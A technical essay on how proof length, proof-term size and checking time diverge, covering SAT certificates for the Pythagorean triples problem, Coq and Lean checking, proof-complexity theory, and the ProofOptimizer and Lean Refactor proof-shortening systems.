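All three rows lead to the same theorem, and the smaller the starting point, the more work remains. A user of the certificate doesn't have to split the problem into cases again, but recreating the proof still means solving every case, which takes about as long as it did originally. The 68-gigabyte figure therefore leaves out 13,000 hours of computation and nearly all of the proof. Heule and colleagues still thought most people would find recreating the proof easier than downloading and unpacking many terabytes.

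Small certificates can also disappear. In *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, Szeider (2026) reports that the project's web page was still online in August 2026 but that its link to the 68-gigabyte archive was dead. Anyone who can't get the files elsewhere would have to start from the top row of the table.

### Why hints make a proof longer and its checker simpler

Heule and colleagues' checker, drat-trim, is a C program that nobody had proved correct. A bug in it could have let a faulty proof through, and Philipp reports a bug of this kind, a soundness defect, in drat-trim.

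In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp set out to check the proof again with a program that they had proved correct in Coq. DRAT makes this hard because the checker has to find the clause that forces each move. That clause is easy to see in the example with four clauses, but in a large proof the checker has to find it among thousands. Programs that do this quickly rely on intricate data structures, which are difficult to reproduce in a proof assistant and to prove correct.

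Their solution was a new format, GRIT, that numbers the clauses and adds *hints*. After each new clause, a GRIT proof lists the earlier clauses that the checker will need, in the order in which it will need them. GRIT can't express the steps that add clauses that don't follow from the others. A closely related format, LRAT, can, and it has become the standard choice for checkers with a correctness proof. In LRAT, the refutation of the four clauses is

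```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds clause number 5, which is "x", with the hint to use clause 1 and then clause 2. The second line adds the empty clause as number 6, with the hint to use clauses 5, 3 and 4. This proof contains twelve numbers, compared with three in the DRAT version, but the checker no longer has to search. It assumes that the new clause is false, looks up the clauses in the hint one at a time, and crosses out every condition already marked false. If one condition is left, it must be true, and the checker moves on to the next clause in the hint. If nothing is left, the checker has found the contradiction and accepts the new clause. If two or more conditions are left, the hint is wrong and the checker rejects the proof.

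Cruz-Filipe and colleagues wrote a complete checker of this kind in 25 lines of Python. Their faster version in C checked 280 proofs from SAT competitions in 14 minutes, while drat-trim took more than 30 hours for the same proofs without hints.

These times don't include finding the hints. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues got them from a modified version of drat-trim, which has to do the whole search to produce them. In a later test on 260 of the same problems, producing the hints took slightly longer than an ordinary drat-trim run. Hints therefore move the difficult part of the work into a program that nobody has to trust, without reducing the total. If drat-trim writes a wrong hint, the certified checker can't complete the step and rejects the proof, so the defect that Philipp found can't lead to a false result here.

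*How to Get More Out of Your Oracles*, by Cruz-Filipe, Larsen and Schneider-Kamp, recommends this division of labour for large proofs in general. They use "oracle" to mean any untrusted program that supplies data to a checker. They had earlier used 27 gigabytes of such data to verify in Coq that sorting nine numbers takes 25 comparisons. Their first checker would have run for about 20 years. They reduced this to just under a week by changing the order in which the data arrived and redesigning the checker to exploit the new order.

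### The certified recheck

Cruz-Filipe and colleagues then applied their checker to the Pythagorean triples proof. The full DRAT proof was not available, so they rebuilt it from the cubes.

| Step | CPU time | Size of the result |
|---|---|---|
| regenerate the proof with a SAT solver | 508 days | 175 terabytes |
| add hints with the modified drat-trim | 871 days | 389 terabytes |
| check it with the certified checker | 2,608 days | none |

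The three steps would take 3,987 days, or about eleven years, on a single core. The checker accepted the proofs for all million cubes, and confirming that the cubes cover every possibility took another twelve minutes.

Adding the hints more than doubled the size of the proof, and checking was still the slowest step, taking five times as long as finding the contradictions. This was partly because the checker stored clauses in search trees that Cruz-Filipe and colleagues had defined and proved correct in Coq. On the competition problems, 20 of the 280 proofs exceeded the time limit with these trees, but every proof finished with OCaml's own sets. For the Pythagorean triples, however, they used the slower version, in which every data structure except the integers came from Coq. It never used more than 67 megabytes of memory, because it read the proof a piece at a time and followed the proof's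 instructions to delete clauses.

### What Coq's kernel checked

Coq's kernel never saw the 389 terabytes. It checked a theorem about the checking program, which is a Coq function called `refute`. The function takes a formula c and a list O of proof steps with hints, and the theorem states that

$$\forall c,\, O, \quad \mathrm{refute}(c, O) = \mathrm{true} \;\rightarrow\; c \text{ is unsatisfiable}.$$

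Since O can be any list at all, wrong or malicious data can't produce a wrong "true".

This is the soundness theorem of a proof by reflection, and the kernel would normally compute refute(c, O) next. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues instead used Coq's *extraction* feature, which translates a Coq function into an ordinary program, here in OCaml, and leaves out the parts that serve only to prove it correct. They compiled this program and ran it outside Coq on the million proofs. In a two-page summary, *The Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem in Coq*, Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp explain that the size of the data made it infeasible to do everything inside Coq, although possible in principle with enough resources.

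As a result, there is no proof term for the statement that every colouring has a one-coloured triple. Coq has proof terms for general theorems that would imply the statement if certain computations returned "true". The computations did return "true", but that result appears in the output of an OCaml program, and a person has to combine it with the theorems. The Pythagorean triples proof therefore has no term size or kernel checking time. It does have a proof script, and *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*, by Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, gives its size as 1,946 lines, or 55.6 kilobytes. An ordinary reflective proof would have had to include the steps and hints as data, so its terms would have taken up hundreds of terabytes.

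The Coq script covers more than the checker. It states the colouring problem, generates the formula, and proves that a valid colouring of all the numbers would make the formula true. It also proves that removing the harmless triples is safe, and that refuting every cube is enough if the cubes cover every possibility. Heule and colleagues had argued for most of this informally. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp, in *Formally Proving the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Conjecture*, add that a later version of the checker can handle every kind of step in the original format, so it can check the simplification proof directly as well. The simplification proof is small. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), which introduced LRAT, reports that a certified checker checked a simplification proof of 68,667 clauses in less than 9 seconds.

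Anyone who accepts the result has to trust some things that the kernel didn't check:

- Coq's extraction and the OCaml compiler work correctly.
- OCaml's built-in integers, which replaced Coq's own numbers for speed, behave the same way.
- The handwritten code that feeds the data to the checker doesn't mix up the formulas.
- Cruz-Filipe and colleagues really did run the checker on every cube.

They regard this as a very small compromise. That seems fair, because a serious error would now have to be in a few simple pieces of software rather than in a SAT solver or drat-trim. But other Coq users can't import the result as a theorem and build on it, as they could with an ordinary proof.

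### `bv_decide` and LRAT proofs in Lean

The Pythagorean triples proof was the largest only until 2017, when Heule solved a similar problem about the equation a + b = c with five colours. That proof was about two petabytes, ten times as large. Proof assistants have become better at using such proofs. Lean now comes with an LRAT checker that its developers have proved correct in Lean, and the tactic `bv_decide` makes it available in ordinary proofs.

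The "bv" stands for bit vectors, which are binary numbers of a fixed length. Here is a typical example:

```
example (a b : BitVec 64) : (a &&& b) + (a ^^^ b) = a ||| b := by
  bv_decide
```

The three symbols combine two numbers bit by bit. `&&&` gives a 1 where both numbers have a 1, `^^^` where exactly one does, and `|||` where at least one does. For 6 and 3, which are 110 and 011 in binary, the equation is 2 + 5 = 7. The theorem covers all 2¹²⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers.

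`bv_decide` gives each bit a true/false variable and writes a formula that is satisfiable only if the equation fails for some pair. It then runs a SAT solver on the formula. If the solver finds no counterexample, Lean checks the solver's LRAT proof with compiled code and records the result as an axiom, as it does for `native_decide`, so the proof term doesn't contain a logical step for each clause. Lean saves the theorem but not the solver's proof, so elaborating the file again means rerunning the SAT solver from the beginning.

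Mathlib has an older command, `lrat_proof`, that avoids the axiom. It turns every line of an LRAT proof into a step of an ordinary proof term, which the kernel checks, so the term grows with the certificate. Szeider tried it on a formula about the pigeonhole principle, in this case that ten pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only nine. The certificate was 63 megabytes, and `lrat_proof` ran out of memory on a machine with 811 gigabytes, so checking 389 terabytes this way is not feasible.

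Szeider's own tool, lrat-catcher, uses Lean's compiled checker but can stop and resume it. The SAT solver sends its proof to Lean while still running, Lean checks each block as it arrives, and neither program writes the proof to disk. Memory use depends mainly on how many clauses the proof is using at one time, usually a tiny fraction of the total. Lean needed less than 4 gigabytes of memory to check a 491-gigabyte certificate. On a smaller certificate, lrat-catcher used about 15 times as much processor time as lrat_isa, the fastest certified checker in the comparison, but lrat_isa only reports whether the certificate is valid and does not produce a Lean theorem.

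The largest theorem that Szeider proved this way is also about colouring. However you colour the numbers from 1 to 312 red or blue, there are always either three evenly spaced red numbers or eighteen evenly spaced blue ones, but some colouring of the numbers from 1 to 311 avoids both. The tool split the problem into 909,558 cases. The SAT solver took 4,045 CPU hours and produced 25.9 terabytes of proof. Lean took 1,087 CPU hours to check the proof, which was not kept afterwards.

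Unlike the Pythagorean triples result in Coq, this is a theorem that other Lean proofs can use. It depends on 914,425 axioms besides the usual three, because Lean adds one for each separate computation. Szeider points out that these aren't 914,425 separate things to trust, since they all depend on the same compiler and supporting code. Checking this theorem took about 150 CPU seconds per gigabyte. At that rate, a 389-terabyte certificate would take roughly 675 CPU days, about a quarter of the time the certified recheck took in 2016. Szeider's case studies do not include the Pythagorean triples, but a Lean theorem about them looks achievable.

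An even larger experiment failed to produce such a theorem, for a reason unrelated to the mathematics. Any 30 points in the plane, no three of them on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. Heule and Manfred Scheucher had proved this with SAT solvers in 2024, and a Lean formalization from the same year took the result of an outside checker as an axiom. Szeider solved all 312,418 cases again and passed 174 terabytes of proof through Lean, which accepted all of it. But an early version of the tool had used the same name for the incoming data in every case. The resulting axioms therefore all refer to a single stream of data and contradict each other, so Szeider does not claim the theorem. The later version gives each stream its own name, but nobody stored the 174 terabytes, so using that version would mean solving every case again.

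## Why script length, term size and checking time disagree

The techniques described so far can put the work of a proof in the script, the proof term, the kernel's check, or a search that neither the script nor the term records. The table shows where the work usually is when the script is one short call.

| Technique | Script length | Term size | Kernel checking time | Unrecorded search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
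| reflection (`decide`) | one word | about the size of the statement and any certificate | the whole computation | finding the certificate, if there is one |
| native computation (`native_decide`) | one word | about the size of the statement | very little | usually none, though the computation leaves only its result |
| certificate tactics (`linarith`, `omega`) | one word, plus any hints | grows with the steps the certificate needs | grows with the term | failed combinations, choice of hints |
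| simplification with case splits | one line | grows with the rewrites and cases | grows with the term | tactics that fail on some cases |
| hammers, after the user replaces the call | one line | the size of the rebuilt proof | grows with the term | the external provers' search |
| SAT certificates (`bv_decide`) | one word | about the size of the statement | very little | the solver's search |

With reflection, the work shows up only in checking time, and with native computation it doesn't show up there either. With certificate tactics, term size and checking time roughly agree, but neither includes the work spent on combinations that failed. Proofs by case split have short scripts but large terms that are slow to check.

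For hammers and `bv_decide`, the external search appears only in the last column. For `bv_decide`, the kernel checking time also excludes the certificate check.

A user can lower any of these figures without finding a simpler proof. Lean users can define their own tactics, so one could define a tactic called `aime` that runs the seventy-line proof of the 1984 AIME problem. The theorem's script would then be one word long, but Lean would do the same work as before. Moving half of a term into a separate lemma makes the term smaller, because it then contains the lemma's name instead of its proof. Replacing `decide` with `native_decide` cuts kernel checking time to almost nothing. Moving a slow lemma to another file cuts the compile time of the first file, because Lean loads the lemma already compiled. If the user leaves the hammer call in the script, the search counts as compile time instead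 of unrecorded search.

Counting the new tactic's definition and the lemma's proof would expose the first two tricks. But it is hard to decide where to stop counting, because nearly every proof in this report relies on a large library and thousands of lines of tactic code.

### Term size and time in Coq

Term size measures what the kernel checks, but it can be only loosely related to checking time. *Performance Engineering of Proof-Based Software Systems at Scale* (Gross, 2021), which surveys what makes Coq slow, gives several examples of this and reports that the total size of the proof term was sometimes, surprisingly, not a bottleneck. It still lists term size among four factors that slowdowns tend to grow with, along with the size of the statement, the number of variables the term introduces, and the number of layers of definitions.

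One example is the statement "True and True and … and True", with n copies of `True`. The obvious proof restates what is left to prove at every step, so its term contains n(n + 1)/2 − 1 copies of `True`, or 1,125,749 for n = 1,500. A user can cut that to 1,500 copies, a factor of about 750, by naming each partial statement and using the names. By Gross's fitted curves, however, the checking time falls only from 1.9 seconds to 0.14, a factor of about 14. It still grows with the square of n because, for each name, Coq has to put the definition back into a statement that keeps getting longer.

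In another example, the same one-line term can be quick or infeasible to check, depending on which definition Coq expands first. Coq has to confirm that id(100!) = 100!, where id returns its input unchanged. If Coq expands id first, the two sides are identical and the check ends. If it expands the factorial first, it starts to compute 100! in unary. Gross's curve for this second route gives about 7 seconds for 10!, and 11! takes eleven times as long, so 100! is infeasible.

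This problem held up Fiat Cryptography, a project that generates verified code for arithmetic on very large numbers. The code is three lines long for each machine word that a number takes up. In the largest case Gross ran, Coq generated the code in 14 seconds and spent the rest of about 211 hours confirming that it matched the output of the verified generator. He estimated from the trend that the case with 17 machine words would have taken more than four million years. The fix was a 21-character instruction that tells Coq to leave one definition until later. The instruction contains no mathematics and doesn't simplify the proof, but with it the fitted curve gives about four minutes for 17 words.

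The order of the commands in a script can also affect checking time. One of Gross's goals in a category theory library was about 3,300 words long when Coq printed it in full, and expanding one definition made it about 18,000 words. When he split the goal into separate equations before expanding the definition, each equation took less than a tenth of a second to prove. In the opposite order, checking took about five times as long. Swapping the two commands doesn't change the script's length, so the extra time here comes from the size of the intermediate goals.

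### Cook and Reckhow's definition of a proof

There is also a theoretical reason why a script's length says so little about the work. In 1979, Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow defined what counts as a proof system for *tautologies*, formulas that are true whatever values their true/false variables take. Krajíček (2019), in *The Cook-Reckhow definition*, explains that a proof system is a function f that turns strings of bits into strings of bits and meets two conditions:

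- A computer can calculate f(w) in polynomial time, which means in at most c·ℓᵏ steps for a string w of length ℓ, where c and k are fixed numbers.
- The outputs of f are exactly the tautologies.

Any string w with f(w) = A is then a proof of A. For an ordinary logical calculus, f reads a list of formulas, checks that each one follows from the earlier ones by the rules, and returns the last. If the list contains a mistake, f returns some fixed tautology, so a faulty proof cannot establish a false statement.

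*Algebraic Proof Complexity* (2016) explains that, under the definition, a proof may be much longer than the tautology it proves, but checking it must be efficient relative to the proof's own length. Whether some proof system has reasonably short proofs of all tautologies is a major open problem. Cook and Reckhow showed that this is equivalent to whether the complexity classes NP and coNP are the same. In any system that meets the definition, though, a short proof is also fairly quick to check.

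Checking a Lean script can take longer than any polynomial in the combined length of the script and its theorem. Suppose a theorem states that a certain formula with 40 true/false variables is a tautology, and the script is `decide`. The statement and script fit on a few lines, but if the decision procedure tries every combination of values, it has to test 2⁴⁰ of them, more than a trillion. Each additional variable makes the theorem slightly longer and doubles the number of combinations. Cook and Reckhow require proofs to be checkable in polynomial time, so in their terms the script is an instruction for finding a proof.

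The size of a Lean or Coq proof term may not reflect how long it takes to check, because the kernel may compute while checking it. Gross points out that the tiny term `@eq_refl bool true`, which proves that `true` equals itself, also proves that a given program stops within N steps, if it does. The kernel checks this by running the program. One more digit in N can allow ten times as much computation.

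The definition also separates the two versions of the Pythagorean triples proof. The full 200-terabyte DRAT proof qualifies, because a checker can verify each step in polynomial time. The 68-gigabyte certificate doesn't, as far as anyone knows, because the checker must solve all the cases again, and no known method does that in polynomial time.

Even in systems that meet the definition, "length" can mean the number of steps or the number of symbols, and the two can be far apart. Cook and Reckhow's example is the pigeonhole principle, that n pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n − 1 holes. Let pᵢⱼ mean that pigeon i is in hole j, and suppose there were an arrangement that worked. Take away pigeon n and the last hole. If some other pigeon was in the last hole, move it to the hole that pigeon n has just left. In the new arrangement, pigeon i is in hole j if

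$$q_{ij} \;=\; p_{ij} \,\lor\, (p_{i,\,n-1} \land p_{nj}).$$

Now n − 1 pigeons each have their own hole among n − 2. Repeating the step eventually gives two pigeons in one hole, which is a contradiction.

Each q contains three p's, so formulas written in the original variables triple in length every round. With 30 pigeons there are 28 rounds, and a single formula at the end contains 3²⁸ variable occurrences, about 23 trillion. If the proof can abbreviate each q with a new variable, 8,120 short definitions are enough.

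Krajíček describes a general relationship in which the smallest size of a proof with abbreviations is proportional to the smallest number of steps in a proof without them, after allowing for the length of the statement. That size also corresponds to the number of different formulas that the proof without abbreviations must contain. The gap in size between proofs with and without abbreviations is much like the gap between counting a proof term as a tree and counting its repeated parts once. It can also depend on the argument. The logician Samuel Buss later found a counting proof of the pigeonhole principle that stays reasonably small without abbreviations.

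### Shorter proofs from stronger axioms

A proof can also become much shorter with no computation behind it. Kurt Gödel, who according to Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, was the first to study the lengths of proofs, announced in 1936 that stronger axioms can have this effect. The usual illustration is a sentence about Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers:

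> This sentence has no proof in PA with fewer than a googolplex of symbols.

A googolplex is 1 followed by a googol of zeros, and a googol is 10¹⁰⁰. Suppose PA had a proof of the sentence with fewer than a googolplex of symbols. Then the sentence would be false, and PA could prove that by checking the short proof, so PA would be inconsistent. If PA is consistent, then, the sentence is true. PA can prove it by checking that no shorter string of symbols is a proof of it, but that takes at least a googolplex of symbols.

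If we add the axiom that PA is consistent, the argument in the last paragraph becomes a short proof. Gödel's own claim was about moving from arithmetic with only numbers to arithmetic that also has sets of numbers, then sets of those sets, and so on. Buss's *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994) gave the first publicly known proof that each such move shortens some proofs by more than any computable function can bound, even if we count only steps.

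In these cases nobody has to run the long proof. The checker reads only the short one, but users have to accept more axioms. `decide` adds no axioms, but the kernel has to do the calculation every time it checks the proof.

If the compiled code is correct, the kernel could in principle confirm each result without the axioms that `native_decide` adds, so those axioms do not make the system stronger in Gödel's sense.

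### Combining length and time

One could try to correct script length by adding a penalty for running time. Algorithmic information theory, which studies the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, has two measures that include running time.

Charles Bennett, a physicist and computer scientist, proposed *logical depth* in the 1980s. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. The depth of x is the running time of the fastest program that outputs x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest one:

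$$\mathrm{depth}_s(x) = \min\{\,\mathrm{time}(p) : p \text{ outputs } x \text{ and } |p| \le K(x) + s\,\}.$$

A file of a trillion zeros is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A file of a trillion coin tosses is shallow too. It almost certainly has no short description, so the best program just contains the file and prints it.

The full Pythagorean triples proof is different. The solvers and the program that writes the formula together make a comparatively short program that can produce the proof, but it takes about 35,000 CPU hours. A program that contained the compressed proof and unpacked it could be much faster, but it would be 14 terabytes long. As far as anyone knows, then, the proof is deep if s, the extra length allowed in exchange for speed, is small, but shallow if s is more than 14 terabytes. Depth is also impossible to calculate in general, because no algorithm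 can find K(x) for every x.

Leonid Levin, another computer scientist, put length and time into one sum:

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p \text{ outputs } x} \bigl(\,|p| + \log_2 \mathrm{time}(p)\,\bigr).$$

Here one extra bit of length counts as much as a doubling of the running time, because of how long it takes to find a program by search. Suppose a computer runs all programs side by side and gives each one half as much time for every extra bit of length. A program of ℓ bits that needs t steps then finishes after about 2^ℓ × t total steps, and the base-2 logarithm of this number is ℓ + log₂ t.

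For a given script, the sum is easy to work out, so we can try it on an example. The numbers here are invented. Script A has 40 tokens and takes 1 second. Script B proves the same theorem with 10 tokens and takes 1,024 seconds, which is ten doublings. If we charge r tokens for each doubling, A scores 40 and B scores 10 + 10r, and the lower score wins:

| Tokens charged per doubling | Script A | Script B | Winner |
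|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | B |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | tie |
| 5 | 40 | 60 | A |

The winner depends on how much weight length gets relative to time. Measuring time in milliseconds instead of seconds wouldn't change the winner, because it would add the same amount to both scores.

Levin's formula fixes the rate at one bit per doubling of checking time, so time counts for very little. If a token is worth 10 bits (also an invented figure), then r = 0.1 and B wins by 11 to 40. B would still win or tie if it took up to 2³⁰⁰ times as long as A, far longer than the age of the universe. The real AIME proofs give a similar result. The slowdown from 0.91 to 10.84 seconds is about 3.6 doublings, so at Levin's rate a saving of four bits, half an ordinary character, would more than offset it.

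The logarithm makes sense for someone searching through programs, but not for someone who compiles a file every day and has to wait 1,024 seconds instead of one. That person could count every second equally, or ignore length and minimise heartbeats. Any such score depends on choosing how many tokens a second is worth, which mathematics doesn't determine. None of these scores includes the work of finding the script.

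### Whether hidden computation should count

People disagree about whether a proof's length should reflect computation. The case for leaving computation out starts from the Poincaré principle that calculations need no proof. *Translating between implicit and explicit versions of proof*, by Blanco, Chihani and Miller, describes this principle as one way to handle a trade-off in certificate design. As with DRAT and LRAT, a certificate with fewer details is smaller but leaves the checker more to work out.

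One example is a list of statements joined by "or", such as "p or q or r or not p". The list is always true if one item is the negation of another. A certificate could name the two items, here the first and the fourth, or omit them, since a checker can find them by trying every pair. A list of 100 items has only 4,950 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly. A person reading the proof also loses very little if the certificate omits the two items.

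Blanco and colleagues also show that details left out of a certificate can be restored. While their checker works through a certificate with gaps, it can produce a second one with the details filled in, which a smaller and simpler kernel can then check. On this view, the short and long certificates are two forms of the same proof, and the choice between them depends on the purpose.

This argument is convincing for the list of 100 items but much weaker for another case in the same paper. One of the paper's certificate formats, for tautologies, consists of the single token `cnf`. When the checker reads it, it rewrites the formula as a collection of clauses and tests each one. The certificate always has the same size, but the checking time can grow exponentially with the size of the formula. We might call this calculation as routine as checking that 2 + 2 = 4, since neither takes any ideas,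 but the sum takes only a moment to check and a reader may never see the `cnf` check finish.

The opposing argument is that length then gives a false picture of how difficult a theorem is, or how much insight its proof contains. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artifical Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, discuss a good test case, the Robbins problem. It asks whether three short axioms are enough to give all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The question was open for about sixty years. A mathematician, Steve Winker, showed that it would be enough to find two expressions s and t for which the axioms imply s ∨ t = s. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP found them:

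$$s = x \lor x, \qquad t = \neg\bigl(\neg(x \lor x \lor x) \lor x\bigr).$$

In Boolean algebra, t is always false, so adding it to s changes nothing. The hard part was proving the equation from Robbins's three axioms. EQP's derivation has 13 lines, but the program took eight days to find it, making 2,612,977 rewrite attempts that produced 49,548 equations. McCune had already spent several weeks on failed runs with other settings.

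Dean and Naibo use the term *discovermental complexity*, from the philosopher Michael Detlefsen, for the difficulty of finding a proof. They argue that this difficulty is unavoidable in general because, for any of the usual axiom systems for mathematics, no algorithm can decide which statements have proofs.

If a proof language had a tactic called `search` that tried all possible proof terms, shortest first, until one worked, every provable theorem would have a one-word script, given enough time and memory. But no computable function of a statement's length could limit how long `search` would take to find a proof when one exists. If there were such a limit, we could run `search` for that long and conclude that the statement has no proof if it found none, and no algorithm can decide provability for every statement.

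The Robbins proof is therefore good evidence that length doesn't measure how hard a proof is to find. But it isn't an example of hidden computation in the sense of `decide` or `cnf`, because its 13 lines give a fair idea of how much there is to check and omit only the search. Including the search would create a new problem, since the eight days it took depended on EQP, its settings and the computers of 1996. A better program might have found the same 13 lines in an hour, and the proof would be no easier to follow.

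The general result about algorithms doesn't give us a better measure either. It applies to an infinite collection of statements, and we can't use it to judge how hard any one of them is. Dean and Naibo take this objection seriously and accept that the questions mathematicians choose to study may be easier or harder than most. They suggest that a statement's logical form, in particular how it combines "for all" and "there exists", may be a rough guide to its difficulty. But they also point out that once a theorem has a proof, the axioms make it equivalent to every other theorem, including 2 + 2 = 4, so it is unclear which form to judge it by.

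Counting running time as well as script length helps a score reward insight in some competition proofs but not in others. In `amc12_2001_p21`, the short proof replaces a factoring argument with 526 cases, so a score that counted time would rightly favour the longer proof, which contains an idea. In `mathd_numbertheory_765`, `omega` is both shorter and faster than checking 448 values, so the same score would still favour it, even though its one-word script gives the reader no idea why the theorem is true.

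It seems reasonable to leave a calculation out of a script when readers don't need to follow it and a computer can repeat it in an acceptable time. Nobody can work out that time from the script's length, so anyone who reports the length of such a proof should also report the running time, as a separate number, so that readers can decide for themselves how to weigh the two.

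## What happens when models are rewarded for shorter proofs

ProofOptimizer, the model that Gu and colleagues trained, found the short but slow proof of the 1984 AIME problem. Its training took into account only whether Lean accepted a proof and how many tokens the proof had, so a proof that took ten seconds to compile counted the same as one of equal length that took one second.

ImProver, which Ahuja and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an earlier and less specialised system. It gives an existing language model, GPT-4o, the intermediate states of a proof, relevant documentation and examples, and prompts it to improve the proof by whatever measure the user chooses. According to Gu and colleagues, this approach can shorten proofs that people wrote but does little for the very long proofs that models write, so they trained a model specifically for those.

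### How ProofOptimizer learned

The tokenizer counts an unbroken run of letters, digits, dots, underscores and apostrophes as one token. It counts most other symbols separately, though a few operators such as `:=` count as one token. The whole AIME proof therefore has five tokens: two tactics, one lemma and two brackets.

A typical success starts from three equations, 3a + b + c = −3, a + 3b + c = 9 and a + b + 3c = 19, and proves that abc = −56. The original proof has 214 tokens. It expresses b and c in terms of a, finds all three numbers and multiplies them. ProofOptimizer's version has 11:

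```
have : a = -4 := by linarith
subst_vars
nlinarith
```

It finds only a, and leaves `nlinarith` to get the product from the remaining equations.

To train the model, Gu and colleagues needed many proofs to shorten. They had another model outline solutions to a large set of problems, then turned the steps into 518,000 small theorems. They discarded those that simple automation could prove, which left 307,000. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved 145,000 of these, and its proofs became the training material.

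The first training method was *expert iteration*. The model writes four shorter versions of each proof, Lean checks them, and the program keeps the shortest valid one. If that version is at most 80% as long as the original, the pair becomes a training example. The next round starts from the shortened proofs. Gu and colleagues ran three rounds.

The second method was reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a numerical reward for each attempt. If x is the original proof, y is the attempt and |x| is the length of x in tokens, the reward is

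$$R(x,y) = \frac{|x|-|y|}{|x|} \quad\text{if } y \text{ is valid and } |y| \le |x|, \qquad R(x,y) = 0 \quad\text{otherwise.}$$

Cutting a proof from 100 tokens to 40 earns 0.6, while a faulty proof earns nothing. The model makes eight attempts at each proof, and the training favours those that score above the average of the eight. If one attempt earns 0.6 and the other seven earn nothing, the average is 0.075, so the successful attempt becomes more likely and the others slightly less likely.

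The first version of Gu and colleagues' paper, from October 2025, gave the top of the fraction as |y| − |x|. That formula would give every successful shortening a negative reward, so the model would do best by failing. The version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, uses the formula above. The model did learn to shorten proofs, so the mistake was almost certainly in the text and not in the program.

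Reinforcement learning made single attempts better but less varied. One attempt by the reinforcement-learning model shortened miniF2F proofs by 63.6% on average, compared with 49.0% after expert iteration alone. With the best of 32 attempts, expert iteration was slightly ahead on miniF2F, by 72.3% to 70.9%, and led on PutnamBench by 26.3% to 21.1%. Gu and colleagues therefore used the expert-iteration model for their main experiment, in which it shortens each proof repeatedly over eight rounds. So the slow proofs came from a model trained on short examples, without the reward formula. Both methods select only for shorter proofs, but the timing results don't show whether the reward makes slow proofs more or less common.

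### Shorter and usually faster

Repeated shortening cut the miniF2F proofs by 87.9% on average and the PutnamBench proofs by 57.2%. Average length fell from 334 tokens to 75 on miniF2F, a 78% cut, and from 1,468 to 811 on PutnamBench, a 45% cut. The first two percentages give every proof equal weight, while the cuts in average length give more weight to long proofs, which the model shortened by a smaller percentage. On miniF2F, the first 64 attempts at each proof produced a 76.6% cut, and the other 2,368 added about 11 percentage points.

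Even a large cut may not make a proof readable. Seed-Prover's proof of the first 2025 IMO problem went from 36,478 tokens to 20,506.

Most of the shortened proofs also ran faster. On miniF2F, 114 of 194 were more than 10% faster, and on PutnamBench, 50 of 75 were. Gu and colleagues attribute this mainly to unnecessary tactics in the original proofs. The rest were less than 10% faster, about the same, or slower, and a few were many times slower.

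The mathematician Heather Macbeth suggested rerunning the experiment with a different measure. The model stayed the same, but in each round the program kept the valid proof with the fewest heartbeats instead of the fewest tokens.

| | Original proofs | Selected for length | Selected for heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, miniF2F | 334 | 75 | 96 |
| Average length, PutnamBench | 1,468 | 811 | 904 |
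| Over 10% faster, miniF2F | – | 114 of 194 | 138 of 194 |
| Over 50% faster, miniF2F | – | 56 of 194 | 81 of 194 |

On miniF2F, this made the proofs an average of 21 tokens longer, and none of the selected proofs was visibly slower than its original. The model had already been proposing faster proofs, but the program had discarded them because they were slightly longer. Gu and colleagues point out that they could also include running time in the training reward, but they didn't try it.

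### Why Lean Refactor's averages point in opposite directions

Lu and colleagues give the language model advice instead of training it. Their system, Lean Refactor, draws on 9,237 written strategies for shortening proofs. To collect them, they gathered more than 200,000 pairs of long and short proofs, had a model describe what had changed in each pair, and merged duplicate descriptions. One strategy replaces separate proofs for each entry of a matrix with a single proof that covers them all. Each strategy comes with the median change in compile time across its pairs and a list of Lean versions in which it works.

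Given a proof to shorten, the system does the following:

1. It splits the proof into pieces and looks up strategies for similar pieces.
2. A language model, in most tests Gemini 3 Flash, plans the changes and makes them one at a time.
3. If Lean rejects a change, the model gets up to three chances to repair it.
4. The system keeps a change if Lean accepts it and the proof is shorter, then plans again, within a budget of 30 model calls.

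When Lu and colleagues chose strategies only by similarity, the system cut miniF2F proofs by 88.4% and PutnamBench proofs by 70.4%. They then tried to save time as well, by *reranking* the similar strategies so that those with the best record on compile time came first. They compiled each finished proof five times. Minus signs mark slowdowns:

| | miniF2F, average cut | miniF2F, seconds saved | PutnamBench, average cut | PutnamBench, seconds saved |
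|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofOptimizer | −12.9% | 0.97 | 21.1% | 8.16 |
| Lean Refactor, no strategies | 26.6% | 3.02 | 36.3% | 7.05 |
| Lean Refactor, by similarity | −104.0% | 1.46 | 37.1% | 8.97 |
| Lean Refactor, reranked | 30.2% | 3.14 | 42.6% | 10.01 |

With strategies chosen by similarity, compile times for the miniF2F proofs rose by about 100% on average, yet fell by an average of 1.46 seconds per proof. Both figures can be right because a proof's compile time can fall by at most 100% but rise by any amount. A few quick proofs that become very slow can therefore outweigh all the others in an average of percentages, while adding only a modest number of seconds.

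Here is an invented example. Nine proofs go from 6 seconds to 3, and a tenth goes from 0.5 seconds to 10.

| Summary of the ten proofs | Result |
|---|---|
| average percentage change | 145% slower |
| average number of seconds saved | 1.75 |
| change in total time | 32% lower |
| median percentage change | 50% lower |

The tenth proof takes twenty times as long as before. That 1,900% rise outweighs the nine cuts of 50% when the percentage changes are averaged, but it adds only 9.5 seconds, while the other nine proofs save 27 seconds in total.

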